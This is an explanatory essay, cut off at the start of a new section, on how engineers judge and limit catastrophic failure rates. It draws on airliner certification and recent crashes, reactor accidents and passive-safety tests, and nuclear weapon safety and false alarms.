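For systems such as flight controls, regulators limit how often a failure may happen according to how severe it would be. A *catastrophic* failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people. It must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. European rules have long contained both conditions, and the FAA wrote the single-failure condition explicitly into its own rule in 2024. Less serious failures may happen more often, usually up to about once in 10 million hours for a *hazardous* failure and once in 100,000 hours for a *major* one.

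Regulators reached the figure of one in a billion by working backwards from experience. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, as a convenient guess, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures. To keep the total accident rate from these failures from rising, each could occur no more than once in a billion hours.

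Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing an aircraft before it enters service, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers calculate the rate instead, mostly with fault trees. Two independent channels that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The rule against single failures protects against mistakes in these calculations, because it forbids any design in which the failure of one part would cause a crash, even if the maker expects that part to fail only once in a trillion hours.

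Software has no such failure rate in these calculations. A former Boeing safety engineer explains in AVweb's *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976* that developers assign each piece of software an assurance level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be, and test it more rigorously at higher levels. The manufacturer must therefore produce more evidence for both hardware and software when a failure could be more severe. If engineers underrate the severity, they can follow the rest of the procedure correctly and still approve a dangerous design.

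### How the 737 MAX got through

This is roughly what happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the tailplane to push the nose back down. In 2016, during development, engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect, so they raised the most MCAS could move it at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

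Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it with the trim switches on the control column. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic outcomes, so this rating allowed MCAS to depend on one vane. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about pilots by moving the tailplane in a simulator, without simulating the failed vane that might cause the movement. In real flight a failed vane also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots had several apparent problems to sort out at once, and Boeing had not explained MCAS in their manuals.

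On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, and 189 people died. The previous evening another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tailplane. The rating therefore had some basis, since some pilots could do what Boeing expected, but the same failure could still be catastrophic for other crews.

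The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The agency estimated that without a correction the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The next crash, on 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and in the United States the grounding lasted 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both vanes, acts only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

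### The MD-11 that lost an engine

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 freighter was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine tore away along with the pylon that held it under the wing. The aircraft rose about 30 feet and crashed beyond the runway. Homendy (2026) confirmed in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* that the crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

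The back of the pylon hangs from two metal eyes, or *lugs*. Both hold the same steel bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins them to the wing. The NTSB's January 2026 *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that the bearing's outer ring had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all around a groove inside the ring and covered about 75 per cent of the broken surface. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* also describes fatigue cracks in both lugs.

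On paper, the mount met the fatigue rules. It had two lugs, and Boeing believed that one would hold if the other failed. The supplier had done a damage-tolerance analysis and classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as *principal structural elements*, meaning parts whose failure could destroy the aircraft. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* said the bearing should have been included, because a broken bearing could make the lugs more prone to fatigue. The lugs would no longer be carrying the load that engineers had assumed for Δ*K* in the crack-growth law. Because both lugs held the same bearing, its failure was a common cause that could damage both.

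There had been warnings for 23 years. An airline reported a broken ring and a bent lug to Boeing in 2002, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026). In September 2007 mechanics found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made 6,058 flights. Boeing's review board decided this was not a safety issue because its analysis showed "practically no growth" of the crack. Boeing did redesign the bearing without the groove, and in 2008 it recommended the new one to airlines in a service letter, which it normally used for information rather than urgent safety matters. Neither that letter nor its 2011 update mentioned damage to the lugs, and the update allowed airlines to fit the old bearing as a replacement.

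Boeing then made the inspections less frequent. Mechanics were originally due to examine the lugs with special equipment once an aircraft reached 19,900 flights. Boeing used a calculation from the original certification to apply for a limit of 29,260, and the FAA agreed. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that the change let airlines do more of their major maintenance at one time. Yet AVweb reports that five bearings had already broken, after between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so under the old limit its lugs would have been due for examination 1,143 flights before the crash, although the cracks might not have been visible by then.

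UPS argues that it relied on Boeing's statements that the problem did not endanger flight and that existing inspections were sufficient. Boeing and FAA officials have acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk. But this mistake was less excusable than the early faith in Aloha's tear straps, because broken bearings had been damaging lugs since 2002. An FAA adviser told the hearing that the cracked lug of 2007 never went through the process Boeing and the agency use to review such events, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had.

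A 1979 crash might also have prompted more concern. A DC-10, the model from which McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11, lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators traced the damage to a maintenance procedure, which may have made it easier to treat the accident as a lesson about maintenance. In *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component*, Godlewski reports Boeing's testimony that the designers had not considered a pylon coming completely off the wing.

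The FAA let MD-11s fly again in May 2026, with new bearings and more frequent inspections. NPR's *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (2026) reports that UPS had already decided to retire its remaining 26. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the NTSB had still not published its final report on the first anniversary of the crash, so there was no official probable cause yet.

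### A software fault in about 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary note from BEA, the French accident investigators. The drop probably happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control its pitch and roll. FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*, citing the US inquiry, reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet but 22 people were injured.

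On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed. A fast particle can strike a memory chip and change a stored 0 to a 1. SIDC's *Single event upset* cites an estimate of about 60 such errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm that November. That storm came after the JetBlue flight, so the estimate is not evidence of what radiation did during that flight.

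Engineers design computers to catch these errors, but this one got through. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, attributes the susceptibility to a software update. Adam Report (2026), a blog, reproduces what appears to be NTSB text, in which Airbus identifies the software's design as a possible contributor in a preliminary assessment. If that is right, radiation only triggered the error, and the weakness came from a change to a computer that already had a long service record.

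AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025) reports that, in the worst case, the elevators could have moved without a command and strained the aircraft beyond its structural limits. EASA ordered airlines to deal with the problem before flying on 30 November. The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that within days, fewer than 100 still needed work. Most airlines could simply reload an earlier version of the software.

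One flawed update had put the same weakness into thousands of aircraft, and duplicate computers could not be relied on to remove it if they ran the same program. But the failure that revealed the weakness had limited consequences. The aircraft recovered and landed, investigators got its recorders and computers, and airlines could go back to an older version of the software.

### Downer's aviation paradox

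Engineers know how reliable airliners are mainly because so many have flown. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that nobody could have established this reliability beforehand, because tests and models have limits that no amount of rigour removes. By this reasoning, people should not be able to build machines as reliable as airliners, yet they have. Downer calls this the *aviation paradox*.

He argues that the formal tests and calculations get too much of the credit. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what they learned from one aircraft still applies to the next. Most airliners since the late 1950s have been metal tubes with jet engines hanging below swept wings, and Boeing still sells versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967. Airlines also fly each design for a very long time. When an aircraft crashes, investigators usually find out why, and manufacturers fix the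 problem in the others.

Rare faults show up sooner in a large fleet than in a small one. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year logs 30 million hours annually, so a fault that occurs once in 10 million hours will appear about three times a year. In a fleet of ten such aircraft, the same fault might not appear for more than 300 years. Concorde was close to this second case. Only 14 entered airline service, and together they made fewer than 100,000 flights. The fleet had no passenger deaths until July 2000, when debris from a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank on take-off from Paris and 113 people died. That crash gave Concorde one of the worst fatal accident rates of any jet airliner. The fleet had made too few flights for its safety record, before or after the crash, to reveal much about the true accident rate.

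Estimated failure rates can be far too low when the technology is new. Boeing had estimated that a lithium-ion battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed within nine days in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. Investigators found short circuits inside the cells but could not establish what had started them. Boeing changed the battery to make another failure less likely, and also put it in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft. The box would contain a fire whatever its cause, so safety no longer depended only on preventing battery failures.

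Downer doubts that other industries can copy aviation's record, and the publisher's summary of his book gives nuclear reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence as examples. These exist in far smaller numbers than airliners, and individual installations often differ. The world's roughly 440 working power reactors together run for fewer than 4 million hours a year, against 30 million for the fleet of airliners above. Their worst failures may also do too much harm to serve as lessons. Airliners became safe partly because societies put up with decades of crashes that killed many people but left the industry able to investigate and rebuild. Software can build up hours of use quickly because a program may run on millions of machines, but its developers may also change it every week, and experience with an old version may not apply to the new one.

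### Doubts about his account

Downer's argument concerns what engineers can know about a machine's safety. It gives reason to doubt a claimed failure rate, but it doesn't show that the true rate is high. A new reactor might be as reliable as an airliner even if nobody could prove it. Still, somebody deciding whether to build the reactor has only the evidence, and not knowing the true rate is already a problem when the worst outcome is very bad.

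Airliners have also changed more than the account suggests. The A320 brought computerised flight controls to mass airline service in 1988, and the 787 introduced a fuselage made largely of carbon fibre in 2011. Neither change reversed the long fall in accident rates. One reply is that manufacturers introduced both technologies in stages. Concorde and military aircraft had electronic flight controls before the A320, and airliners had carbon-fibre tail parts for decades before the 787. This is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that designs must stay much the same. Reliability seems to depend on whether each step is small enough for earlier experience to remain useful, and the MAX suggests that engineers can misjudge this even when the aircraft looks familiar.

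The recent accidents also raise doubts about whether aviation learns as well as Downer's account requires. The MD-11 had the stable design and the long service history, and there had been reports of the fault since 2002, but people filed them under different headings or did not pass them on. Of the ten earlier bearing failures that Aviation Week counts, Boeing heard about seven and the FAA about four. Service hours expose faults, but somebody also has to recognise what those faults mean. After the Lion Air crash, the cause was clear within weeks and the FAA had an estimate of the danger, but the correction came too late to prevent the crash in Ethiopia.

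Other industries may be able to learn from smaller failures, without needing crashes. The A320 recall followed an incident in which nobody died. Nuclear operators also report minor faults to one another, although lessons from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. A near miss also shows only the part of an accident that happened. The nine MD-11s found with broken bearings before the Louisville crash had all kept their engines, which Boeing could take as evidence that the lugs would hold.

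## Can a reactor or a nuclear weapon be built to fail harmlessly?

Operators of large reactors can't learn from disasters as airlines have, so designers have looked for ways to make a reactor fail without doing much harm. Control rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut drops them in, on the same principle as Westinghouse's train brake. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a *scram*. It normally stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the reactor goes on producing heat afterward.

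### Heat after shutdown

When a uranium atom splits, it leaves radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat as they decay. In the 1940s the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner worked out a rough formula for this *decay heat*:

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

Here *P* is the decay heat, *P*₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, *T* is how long it ran and *t* is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. If the reactor has run for a year, the decay heat is about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour, 0.5 per cent after a day and 0.25 per cent after a week. A day after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away 6 kilograms of water every second.

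A reactor that has just shut down is therefore not yet in a safe state. Most power reactors rely on *active cooling*, in which pumps push water through the core, and the pumps need electricity. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compiled estimates of how the three best-known accidents unfolded in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016):

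| Accident | Hours until core damage | Hours until release | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | about 0 | about 0 | 1,200,000 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 (three reactors) | 4, 42 and 77 | 15, 66 and 109 | 130,000 |

About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the accident released less than a two-millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl. A containment building, a thick concrete shell around the reactor, held in nearly everything. The accident ruined the plant but did little measurable harm to anyone outside it, so it comes close to a bounded failure.

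### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down as intended. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, but diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site.

The plant had 13 backup generators, and the flood disabled all but one. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, worked out how unlikely this would seem to someone who treated the generators as independent. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail is

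13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 10⁻¹¹,

or about one in 85 billion. But one wave could reach nearly all of them. It also flooded switchgear and batteries, so some generators that stayed dry had no way to deliver their power. This was a common-cause failure of several layers of defence in depth. Pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept two of the cores cool for longer, which is why those cores lasted 42 and 77 hours instead of four.

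### A shutdown that added power at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the emergency shutdown itself was dangerous. On 26 April 1986, operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. They had brought the reactor to low power and withdrawn nearly all its control rods.

*Reactivity* measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow or die away. Chernobyl's control rods had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so for a few seconds the rod added reactivity there. This would have mattered little if many rods had already been partly inserted, but that night the power surged. The cooling water boiled, the loss of water added still more reactivity,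 and explosions destroyed the reactor.

Investigators have disagreed about how far the power surge had progressed when somebody pressed the shutdown button, but they agree that inserting the rods could make a surge worse just when operators needed to stop it. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor in Lithuania, but they did not correct it until after the Chernobyl accident. The designers had assumed that inserting the rods was always safe, but that depended on the state of the core.

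### EBR-II loses its pumps

A reactor with *passive safety* relies on natural processes such as gravity, thermal expansion and convection, so it needs no pumps or operators to protect it. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory tested this idea in Idaho on 3 April 1986, three weeks before the Chernobyl accident. Their reactor, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), was small, producing 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core and main pumps sat in a large tank of liquid sodium, which carries heat well and doesn't need high pressure to stay liquid.

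*Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests that day, both from full power. In one, the engineers bypassed the automatic trips that would normally scram the reactor when its coolant slowed. They then cut power to the pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. The sodium in the core heated and the core expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died away. Natural circulation of the sodium then carried off the decay heat.

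The engineers had calculated that, allowing for uncertainty, the metal casing around the hottest fuel might reach 802°C, above their normal limit of 715°C for such an event. So before the test they heated a fuel assembly until it failed, to find out how long the fuel could withstand higher temperatures. In the test, the measured coolant temperatures agreed well with the predictions and the core was undamaged.

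In the other test they stopped the flow of sodium that normally carried heat away from the tank to the steam plant. The tank grew warmer, and so did the sodium entering the core. Reactor physicists measure reactivity in "dollars", where one dollar is enough to make the reaction grow too fast to control. The reactor gained about 0.30 dollars of reactivity in falling from full power to zero, and each extra degree Fahrenheit in the incoming sodium removed about 0.004. The temperature rise needed to shut it down was therefore

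0.30 / 0.004 = 75°F,

or about 42°C. The temperature at the top of the core fell throughout, so this was the milder of the two tests.

Critics had objected that nobody could test such a design directly without risking the reactor, which echoes Jones and colleagues' doubts about a trial nuclear plant. In response, Planchon and colleagues ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, beginning at about 17 per cent of full power, and compared each result with their predictions before going further. This answers part of the objection by showing that engineers can confirm a prediction in safe steps, but it doesn't help them discover an accident they haven't imagined.

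The precautions also show what the tests left out. The engineers installed a special scram in case the core became too hot. They switched off the motors that moved the control rods, because their analysis showed that a rod withdrawn by mistake could easily overpower the natural shutdown. The reactor would also have needed the special scram if the pumps had stopped much faster at high power. According to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, work on surviving sudden increases in power was still under way. EBR-II also used metal fuel, whereas most power reactors burn uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly. Planchon and colleagues expected a sodium-cooled core fuelled with uranium oxide to respond much less favourably.

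Idaho National Laboratory says the pump test simulated the failures that caused the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. The comparison with Three Mile Island is reasonable, since that core melted for lack of cooling. But a power surge destroyed Chernobyl's reactor, and the engineers at EBR-II had taken care to prevent such a surge.

### HTR-PM loses its power supply

Engineers from Tsinghua University carried out similar tests in August and September 2023 on HTR-PM, a commercial plant at Shidao Bay in Shandong, China. Its two helium-cooled reactors share a turbine. Each reactor holds a heap of graphite balls 6 centimetres across, and each ball contains thousands of uranium particles about a millimetre wide. Layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each particle trap radioactive material up to a tested limit of about 1,620°C.

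Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that each cubic metre of the core produces about 3.2 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for a conventional pressurised-water reactor. After shutdown, the heat can travel without pumps through the graphite and the steel vessel to cooling panels outside. This works only if the reactor is small. A core produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so a core twice as wide and twice as tall produces eight times the heat with only four times the surface. Dong (2025), in *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP*, puts the usual size at around 200 megawatts of heat, so a utility would need 15 of these reactors to match one that produces 3,000. The designers estimate that HTR-PM's electricity costs about 20 per cent more than an ordinary plant's, and they hope that mass production will close the gap.

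In each test the engineers ran one reactor at 200 megawatts, then cut power to its helium blower and feedwater pump. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that they monitored temperatures for 50 hours. The temperature peaked at around 900°C, then fell and levelled off. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor stabilised after about 35 hours and the fuel did not deteriorate.

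### Is it meltdown-proof?

Headlines claimed more than the test showed. IFLScience, for example, ran the headline *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor*, although the engineers quoted in the article said only that they had confirmed an "inherent safety feature". Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), who reported the tests, define inherent safety as depending solely on the laws of nature. Dong later made the broader claim that they had confirmed the existence of "commercial-scale inherently safe nuclear reactors".

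The German nuclear safety organisation GRS objects to that wording. In *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, GRS accepts that the design should make a meltdown physically impossible. It prefers to call HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, because a design that rules out one kind of accident may still allow others. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave similar advice in the early 1990s.

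GRS also points out that the control rods went in during the tests, so the tests showed that the reactor could shed its decay heat after a normal scram, but not that it would survive a failure to scram. The engineers also kept the helium pressure under control. If the helium escaped, the core would lose heat less easily, although GRS says simple calculations show that passive cooling would still be enough. GRS gives each reactor's full power as 250 megawatts, not 200.

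GRS worries most about accidents in which water or air enters the reactor. The steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the reactor, so a broken tube could force steam into the core. That would add reactivity, corrode the graphite and perhaps open the safety valves. The designers placed the steam generator below the reactor and gave operators ways to isolate it and release its pressure. Air could also damage the graphite, but GRS thinks a serious inflow would require two leaks at once, which it considers fairly unlikely.

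The design also has no pressure-tight containment like the one at Three Mile Island. The designers rely on the coated particles instead, and expect filters to catch the little that escapes. This is reasonable as long as the coatings hold, but it leaves less protection against anything that damages many particles at once, such as a batch of badly made fuel. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) describes experiments planned on another helium-cooled reactor to examine some of the gaps, including a failure to scram and weakened cooling outside the vessel.

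HTR-PM's design removes the most feared accident at its source, which is what Möller and Hansson mean by inherently safe design. It protects against water and air in the ordinary way, with valves and barriers that can fail.

### Do reactors melt more often than engineers calculate?

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a reactor will suffer core damage. They start with an event such as a burst pipe and trace each sequence of events that could follow, depending on which safeguards work. They then estimate how often each sequence would occur and add up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a typical total of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in about 26,000 years for one reactor.

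Makers of newer reactors claim much lower figures. Raju cites 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ for the French EPR and 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for the American AP1000, or once in about 1.4 million and 2 million reactor-years. He compares them with the record. By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and Raju counts eight in which a significant amount of fuel melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, three at Fukushima, and one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany. The observed rate is

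8 / 15,247 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻⁴,

or one meltdown per 1,906 reactor-years. At the rate claimed for the EPR, the same 15,247 reactor-years should have produced about 0.01 meltdowns. Raju concludes that the makers' figures cannot be right, and that even a steady improvement in safety over the decades would not reconcile them with the record.

Siu and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, whether they were built in the Soviet Union or in Pennsylvania, and leaves out what engineers changed after each accident. The result also depends on what analysts count. Published estimates range from about one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500, partly because some analysts include experimental reactors or look only at one design. Counting Fukushima as a single accident reduces Raju's eight to six. He also lists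 Three Mile Island among the large releases of radioactivity, but it released 0.55 terabecquerels of iodine-131, and Britain's threshold for a large release is 10,000.

The objections weaken Raju's strongest conclusion. No EPR or AP1000 had started up by 2012, so none of the meltdowns happened in one. The record shows that such figures are too low for older reactors, but it can't show whether they are accurate for the new designs.

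A fairer test uses risk assessments of the plants that were running. Siu and colleagues report an average of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents per reactor-year for US plants, and American light-water reactors had suffered one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the assessed rate, one would expect 0.19 accidents in that time, or about a 17 per cent chance of at least one. The American record is therefore consistent with the assessments but too short to confirm them. At the same rate, one would expect 0.76 meltdowns worldwide up to 2012, but there were eight. Either reactors elsewhere were much more dangerous than American ones are now, or the assessments leave something out, and probably both are true.

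No reactor melted down from 2013 to 2025. GRS counts 415 operating reactors, which would add roughly 5,400 reactor-years over that period. At Raju's rate, the chance of having no meltdown in that time was only about 6 per cent, so this is modest evidence that the risk has fallen. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates the risk from the cost of past accidents, and gives an even chance of another event at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

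Siu and colleagues, who work for a regulator that relies on these assessments, acknowledge that analysts usually do not put a number on accidents they have not thought of, and that the overall uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. They think the method is more dependable for comparing two versions of the same plant, because many of the errors affect both and cancel out. An engineer can then learn that a second pump would halve a particular risk without knowing the plant's total risk, but a government deciding whether to build the plant needs the total. In *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents*, written after the accident, Perrow still thought some systems were too dangerous to exist.

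### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons face a conflict that reactor designers largely avoid. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, states that a weapon must always work when needed and never go off otherwise. But every switch that might prevent an accident might also make a deliberate launch fail. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the US laboratory responsible for many of the non-nuclear parts, proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads. The Army objected that it would make the weapons less reliable.

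Early American bombs were safer in one respect, because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* counts more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960, and these early bombs could not have produced a nuclear explosion in any of them. In the late 1950s the United States moved to weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside, which could be readied faster but depended on switches for safety.

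On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One fell freely and broke apart, while the other came down by parachute. The aircraft's break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, noted that short circuits and human error had sometimes left such switches on the wrong setting in other aircraft.

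Defence officials had meanwhile been trying to decide what risk the public would accept. One early study proposed that accidental explosions should be no more frequent than major natural disasters, and allowed one chance in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set stricter limits for each weapon:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
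- In an accident such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed one in a million.
- The weapon must be *one-point safe*. If its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million.

If 30 weapons that met the second limit were in accidents, the chance of any exploding would be about 3 in 100,000. But nobody could show that existing weapons met it. Too few had been in accidents to give meaningful statistics. When Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components, supposedly safe ones behaved unpredictably. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and switches closed on impact.

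The engineers responded with a design that does not depend on predicting the accident. They surround the parts needed for detonation with a barrier that keeps out stray energy. A *strong link* is a switch in that barrier that stays open unless it receives a complicated signal that a fire or short circuit is unlikely to imitate. A wrong signal makes it lock. A *weak link* is a part the weapon cannot work without. The engineers choose one that a fire will ruin before the barrier gives way, so the weapon should become a dud whatever caused the fire.

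This comes close to a harmless failure, but the official figures assume that two subsystems fail independently. As with airliners, designers can't demonstrate such low failure rates by testing, so they calculate them by combining the rates of the two subsystems, each at most one in a thousand. Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. Adoption was also slow. In 1990, more than 20 years after Sandia recommended the new approach, only about half the American stockpile had it.

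A weapon that fails without a nuclear explosion can still do harm. In 1966 a B-52 and its refuelling tanker collided over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In 1980 a repairman at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket that punctured a fuel tank. The fuel exploded more than eight hours later, killing one person and throwing a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* credits a safety mechanism in the warhead with preventing a nuclear explosion. Mello (1995), a critic of further spending on safety, accepted in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the weapons the United States planned to keep were fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion, but not against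 a fire that spread plutonium.

### Three false warnings

A nuclear war could also begin by mistake even if every weapon worked properly. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. A training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles.

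On 3 June 1980 the displays again showed missiles on the way, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip was putting 2s in place of zeros in the count of missiles. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, so officers doubted them. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the false alarm.

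Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, studied the US record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found it closer to Perrow's theory than to the Berkeley researchers'. He argued that safeguards had sometimes created new dangers. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that its crew could report whether the base had survived if communications failed. In January 1968 the bomber on this mission crashed about seven miles from the runway with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the loss of the radar for the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military organisations had strong reasons to present near misses as proof that the system worked, which made the incidents harder to learn from.

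Defenders of the system reply that it worked. No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and in each false alarm people compared the warning with other evidence and held back. In 1979 and 1980, several steps remained between the warnings on the screens and an order to launch, which is a fair objection to describing those events as seconds from war. The defense is weaker for Goldsboro, where only one switch still prevented a nuclear explosion, and for Petrov, because the system was not designed to rely on his doubts. A few dozen accidents and false alarms are also too few to show how many more the safeguards would withstand.

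### A safe warhead and a safe deterrent

A warhead has a safe state, because a dud harms nobody, but a nuclear deterrence system may have none. If it launches on a false warning, it starts a war, and if it doesn't launch during a real attack, the country may lose its weapons before it can use them. Once an enemy believes the system won't launch, deterrence may fail.

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose an attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance of coming on any given day, and a sensor detects nine attacks out of ten but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real. If commanders wait for a second, independent sensor with the same error rates to agree, nearly nine in ten confirmed alarms will be real. But an attack will go unconfirmed if either sensor misses it, so the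 share of attacks missed will rise from 10 per cent to about 19.

More time helps with both errors. Submarines are hard to find, so a country that relies on them can wait for the first explosions before deciding, and doing nothing for an hour is fairly safe. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between continents, so a government that fears losing its own missiles has only minutes to decide. Submarines don't remove the problem, because their commanders must still be able to receive a genuine order and reject a false one.

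Weaver describes a 2012 workshop on American nuclear weapons where specialists were less worried about the warheads than about command and control and cyber attacks. He suggests adding more fail-safe features to command systems, as long as they don't interfere with legitimate messages. A strong link can meet that condition because its designers choose the one signal it will accept. Officers watching for an attack have no control over what a real one will look like, and for the first few minutes it may look the same as a false alarm.

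## Can testing and duplicated systems show that failure is rare enough?

Limits such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours are too strict to check by testing, so engineers often estimate the risk by multiplying the failure rates of parts that back each other up. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well each rate was tested and whether the parts fail independently.

### What a clean test record shows

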